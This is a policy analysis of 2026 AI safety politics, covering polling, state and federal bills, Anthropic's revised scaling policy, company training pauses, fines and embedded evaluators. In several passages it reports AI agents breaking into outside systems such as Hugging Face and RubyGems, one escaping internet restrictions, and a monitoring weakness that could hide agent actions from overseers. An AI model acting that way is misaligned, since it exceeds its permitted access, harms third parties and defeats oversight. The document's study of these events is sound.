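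The effect of a scandal can depend on whether a bill is already under debate. In Grossmann's (2026) interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and his coauthor Taeku Lee discuss Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations that technology companies had shared users' information with intelligence agencies. The European Parliament was already debating a privacy law, which lobbyists were filling with exceptions, and public anger led its members to make the law much stricter. The Obama administration had no bill ready. By the time it produced one, it had promised to consult the technology companies, and the weakened proposal never passed.

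In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Whittlestone applied similar logic to AI and urged safety advocates to draft regulation that had no chance at the time, so that it would be ready after an incident.

### The break-ins and the calls to slow down

Starting in July, companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside systems during tests. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months earlier.

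That puts the RubyGems attack around May, when Illinois legislators were considering SB 315. An incident can't affect politics until someone makes it public, so developers have some control over when it has a political effect, unless the law makes them report it.

The best-known calls to slow down came in September. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee there, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in an essay that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the result was "mass panic", the worst setting for making sound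 policy.

Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the real reason for a slowdown could be the companies' finances rather than safety, because Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money so quickly. They also object to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest developers should be allowed to coordinate, which they see as a step toward a cartel. Whatever the motive, the executives' calls make it harder to tell who is winning. A developer that asks for a rule doesn't lose when legislators pass it, so public attention has led to a defeat for developers only if the rule is stricter than they wanted.

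### What pollsters asked

On November 3, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also flipped six governorships, giving them 30, their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues.

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that counts differ between trackers, partly because some results were incomplete. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes urging officials to act.

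It is harder to say what voters wanted done about AI itself. Most were uneasy before the break-ins but didn't clearly trust anyone to respond. In January, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In an NBC poll reported by Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 20 percent thought Republicans handled AI better and 19 percent preferred Democrats. By October, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

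The headline figures come from different questions:

| When, in 2026 | Who answered | What the question was about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Registered voters | Speed at which the use of AI is moving | About 60% said too quickly | Fox News |
| March | Registered voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said they do | Newsmax |
| September | Americans | Speed of AI's development | 64% said too fast | AP |
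| October | Americans | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% said bad | The Pulse of NH |
| November | Midterm voters | Whether AI will harm or help society more | Two-thirds said harm | NDTV Profit |

None of these questions was repeated, so the table can't show exactly how opinion changed. The two closest questions, asked in January and September, got similar results even though the first disclosures came between them. The incidents may therefore have done more to make existing worries matter more to people than to change their minds.

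In the most quoted result from NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers mattered a great deal in their choice of a candidate for Congress, according to Free Press Journal. Because the question combined the two, it can't show how many people were thinking about the safety of AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same result, 23 percent "crucial" and 33 percent "major", as a finding about data centers alone.

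According to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, the exit poll also asked voters to choose the country's most important issue from six options, none of which was AI. The economy came first with 39 percent and the state of democracy second with 33 percent. Separately, 44 percent said that opposing Trump was one reason for their House vote. The Democratic victory gave power to more people who favor AI regulation, but the election wasn't a referendum on AI.

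### Which measures moved after July

Most of the measures that had made the greatest progress by December began before the break-ins became public.

| Measure | When it began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's compulsory audit | Announced and passed in May | Signed in July |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside evaluators and auditors | First introduced in 2025 | Signed in September |
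| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, introduced in July | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | In committee in late November |
| White House Accord | September | Signed, but voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposed |

The Illinois law can't be credited to the disclosures, because its text was final before July and it had passed with veto-proof majorities. Their effect on the California bills is less clear. Newsom signed the bills at the height of the September alarm, which may have made the decision easier, but California governors often sign bills in September. In both states, attention could have affected the governor's decision more easily than the content of the legislation.

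At the federal level, attention most clearly affected the number of proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and one that would direct a federal agency to write security standards for those agents. The firm doesn't date all of these bills, so some may have been in preparation before July, but their subjects closely match the break-ins.

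Some of the new proposals are much stricter than earlier ones. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems. As of December, these were still only proposals, as were federal requirements for continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

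The FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that events changed an existing bill. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Both changes respond to concerns that became prominent during the year. But she was rewriting the bill after the election, when her party needed fewer Republican votes, so the new majority, the break-ins or both could have led her to make it stricter.

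By early December Congress had passed no binding safety duty for frontier developers. In Kingdon's terms, the agenda window had opened, but nobody had got a law through the decision window. The only new commitment that moved quickly was the White House Accord, which the companies were willing to sign. But five months is a short time to pass a federal law. Europe did not finish strengthening its privacy law until 2016, almost three years after Snowden's disclosures.

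Earlier events show that public attention isn't enough by itself and isn't always necessary. SB 1047 attracted actors, billionaires and national news coverage in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That decision followed private talks among officials and companies rather than demands from voters. Officials can become alarmed about a model long before the public does.

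### Data centers are not model safety

The public anger in the midterms may not lead to safety rules for AI models. Voters were angry about electricity bills before any of the 2026 incidents. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025) reported that electricity costs were a key issue in that November's elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, Democrats ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities.

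In August 2026, survey researchers writing in The Conversation asked Americans to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Of all respondents, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its developers. A voter who mainly wants lower bills may be satisfied if the data center pays for its own power, even if nobody tests the models it runs.

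Politicians' response to the backlash supports this objection. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new data center permits during the campaign and still lost. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25, according to Crowell & Moring, to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from data centers' energy costs, and no frontier safety bill had come that far.

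Research on Congress suggests the same. A 2024 study by Schiff, which Signé summarizes, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what Congress paid attention to when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. Data centers give voters an economic reason to care about AI, which rules on evaluating models usually don't.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centers, or a fight over a local data center may turn people against AI. The first would be better for safety advocates, because blocking construction would do little to satisfy people worried about the technology itself.

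Concern about hacking is a better basis for safety rules because it is widespread in both parties and closely matches what happened. It could support incident reporting and cybersecurity requirements. Support for halting AI development may be harder to build, since only 33 percent of Americans in the October poll saw a high risk of human extinction.

### Will the window stay open?

The Commons Library summary of Kingdon's theory lists several ways a policy window can close, including when the crisis passes or no single alternative emerges. In December, Congress was already at risk of not settling on one alternative, because members had several competing bills and hadn't agreed on whether to override state laws.

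They also disagreed about who should write the law. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but that some future committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Baumgartner and Jones would see a new committee as a way for outsiders to challenge the groups that dominate an issue. Existing committees could also write a strong law, but they may spend months disputing which of them should handle the bill.

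President Trump is a larger obstacle. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and he keeps his veto. His opposition could also turn AI into a partisan issue. Culpepper and Lee told Grossmann that corporate scandals work best when people in both parties interpret them the same way. The parties once largely agreed on climate change. By 2015, when journalists revealed what Exxon had known about global warming, the issue was so partisan that Republicans who read about the scandal didn't want more regulation.

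AI hasn't reached that point. In March 2026, 58 percent of Republicans were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. More than two dozen House members have since joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, which plans to write bills and investigate incidents as they happen.

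Democratic committee chairs can also keep the issue in the news by calling witnesses and demanding documents, without Trump's consent. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin used subpoenaed emails to show that Goldman Sachs employees had privately disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Senate Republicans had been blocking a financial reform bill, but they gave in within days because they didn't want to seem to defend the bank. President Obama wanted to sign that bill, however, whereas an AI hearing would have to make opposition just as embarrassing for a president who has sided with the industry.

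## Who makes an adopted measure hold

The people who get a safety measure adopted often can't make developers comply with it. Legislators usually leave enforcement to an attorney general or an agency, and a company that writes its own safety policy can also change it. A correct explanation of who gets measures adopted may therefore be wrong about who makes developers comply with them.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

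From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI, a policy research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

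Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about safety.
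- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" for giving up its pledge to pause, in a statement to Business Insider reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument depends on how rivals respond. If they would release equally capable models anyway, a pause removes only one company's share of the risk, but if they slowed down too, it would do much more good. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave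 up the pledge before anyone could see what rivals would do.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model that could automate its AI research, but only in two situations. One is when the company has a significant lead over its rivals. The other is when every rival with such a model can make a strong case that the model's risks are contained, but Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. No regulator, customer or funder had to agree to the February revision.

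An Anthropic employee who defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the company had always been able to change the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied in the comments on LessWrong's copy that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relayed a TechCrunch report in Greek, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

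State law does little to stop such revisions. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. This fits the prediction that developers will remain free to loosen their policies.

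### Pauses that no official ordered

Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some of their work in the following months. Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. The main accounts of the summer are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For September, Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quote OpenAI at length. Reuters adds details about Anthropic's tests.

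Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| What the company paused | Trigger | How the pause ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The July attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI strengthened its research systems; it restarted its largest run on August 28 | OpenAI, OpenAI |
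| OpenAI: parts of the development and release of its Astra model | Tests that couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient by September 1 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Three incidents disclosed on July 30 | Anthropic added safeguards; some training was still paused on August 31 | Anthropic, Reuters |
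| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models, for 11 days | An agent's escape from internet restrictions on September 20 | OpenAI tested and repaired its systems; it resumed on October 1 | Business Standard, ANI |

None of the laws covered so far gave officials clear power to order these training pauses. The Commerce Department's June directive had restricted who could use Anthropic's finished models, and state attorneys general can mainly seek fines. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration about the Astra delay. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing companies to slow down, but that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting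 on brakes".

The Astra delay is the best evidence that a company's own rules can constrain it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI did so, and reported significant delays to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. SB 53 may have added some pressure, since it requires OpenAI to follow its published framework.

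The September incident is less reassuring. In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority security alert was false. In September, the training run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as the standard allowed.

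Outsiders also couldn't confirm that OpenAI was ready to resume training. In a pilot review, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

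Anthropic paused some training within months of dropping its pledge to pause, so the pledge wasn't necessary for a pause. But the summer's pauses lasted days or weeks, whereas the old pledge could have stopped a model indefinitely. These short pauses don't show that either company would stop long enough for a rival to overtake it.

### Grading voluntary commitments

Before 2026, researchers had found that companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only public information to score 16 companies on the promises those companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, while the average was little more than half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored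 zero.

A score of zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security measures secret, so the scores measure disclosure more reliably than compliance. But a promise is easier to break when nobody outside the company can check it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. The companies had kept their promise to publish a framework, but they hadn't committed themselves to much. Most frameworks didn't say how much risk was acceptable or which capabilities would lead the company to pause development.

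For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

All three assessments are partly out of date because they predate Anthropic's revised policy and the pauses. They also can't show what would have happened without the commitments. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. This is plausible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so.

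### Europe's powers and California's silence

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can start with an informal dialogue, then send a formal request for documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, limit a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to an information request. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

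These powers are much stronger than those of any American state, but the Commission may be slow to use them. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under another digital law and took two years to issue a €120 million fine. American officials condemned the fine, so the Commission can expect similar pressure if it penalizes an American AI developer.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came a month later. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public couldn't tell whether it had accepted OpenAI's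 explanation, was still looking into the allegation or had never started.

SB 53's definitions also limit what the state learns. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and any model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that harms nobody and involves no such deception may not be reportable. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, but it did not necessarily have to report each incident to California.

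The Federal Trade Commission could give voluntary promises some legal force. Federal law lets it act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include misrepresenting a safety practice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agency has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. An order against a company for breaking its safety promises would support the view that governments decide, even if the company wrote the promises.

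But governments don't reliably carry out their own AI rules either. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements from public records. The paper also distinguishes a duty placed on an institution from a right that an affected person can invoke. Injured people can't sue under the three state frontier laws, so nobody else can enforce them if the attorney general has other priorities.

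### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado had one of the country's broadest AI laws for two years without enforcing it. The law covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced the law in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect.

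The long delay gave opponents who had lost the vote several chances to weaken or repeal the law. Businesses could point to the cost of preparing for it, and the federal government, which had not intervened when the law passed, could still do so. No single group clearly caused the repeal, but opponents only had to succeed once before the deadline.

Illinois's audit requirement faces the same risk because it takes effect about a year and a half after Pritzker signed the law. Near-unanimous support in the legislature makes repeal less likely than in Colorado, but Congress could still override the requirement.

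### How the fines compare with revenue

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and $3 million in 79 minutes. A European fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be $600 million, or 11 days' worth. Even a developer just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold would earn $1 million in less than 18 hours.

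The fine is better compared with the cost of complying. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored, a developer that spends $5 million on that computing pays $1 million for monitoring, and one that spends $100 million pays $20 million, which is 20 times the maximum fine in California. A company that cared only about these two costs would often save money by dropping the monitoring and paying the fine, even if it was certain to be caught.

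Fines can add up over several violations, and a developer sued by the state could lose customers or have to delay a sale of shares. OpenAI evidently had reasons other than California's fines to pay for its monitoring. But the calculation suggests that state penalties deter developers mainly through bad publicity. This supports Culpepper's argument about public attention more than the view that state officials can compel compliance by themselves.

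### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers can punish an unsafe developer by leaving, but they also want its best models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, before the export controls led it to suspend the model. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, said access to Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet. Amazon's report on Fable, by contrast, helped trigger those controls. Customers pushed both for and against restrictions, as pluralists would expect, and Amazon, the customer with the most evident effect, was also a major investor in Anthropic.

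Insurers could require businesses to use audited AI systems as a condition of coverage. But in 2025 several insurers sought blanket exclusions, which give a developer's customers no list of safeguards to demand.

Lawsuits have changed some practices without a new AI law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls the following month. It had other reasons to act, including public criticism, but the case shows that a family can use ordinary liability law to put pressure on a large developer, which supports pluralism. Courts will probably be less useful against catastrophic risks, because they usually act after someone has been harmed.

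### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators are the newest source of pressure. They used to test models mainly just before release, which can miss what happens during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the argument is supported by Anthropic's admission that its own pre-release audits had given it no warning of the misbehavior behind its incidents.

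Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

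OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. But he argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. A company can thus appear to comply by citing the weaker of two promises.

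Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if they were right, SB 53 might not have protected them, because it covers reports to certain officials and managers but does not mention outside evaluators.

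Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another weakness. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. Philanthropists could then affect compliance by paying for evaluators who don't depend on the developer's fees.

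That arrangement would resemble the exchange described by the coalition view, in which developers provide access and funders pay for expertise. Government evaluators can add their own evidence. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Reuters. A METR researcher who finds a serious problem at Anthropic can publish it but can't stop the model's release, and Anthropic can withdraw the researcher's access.
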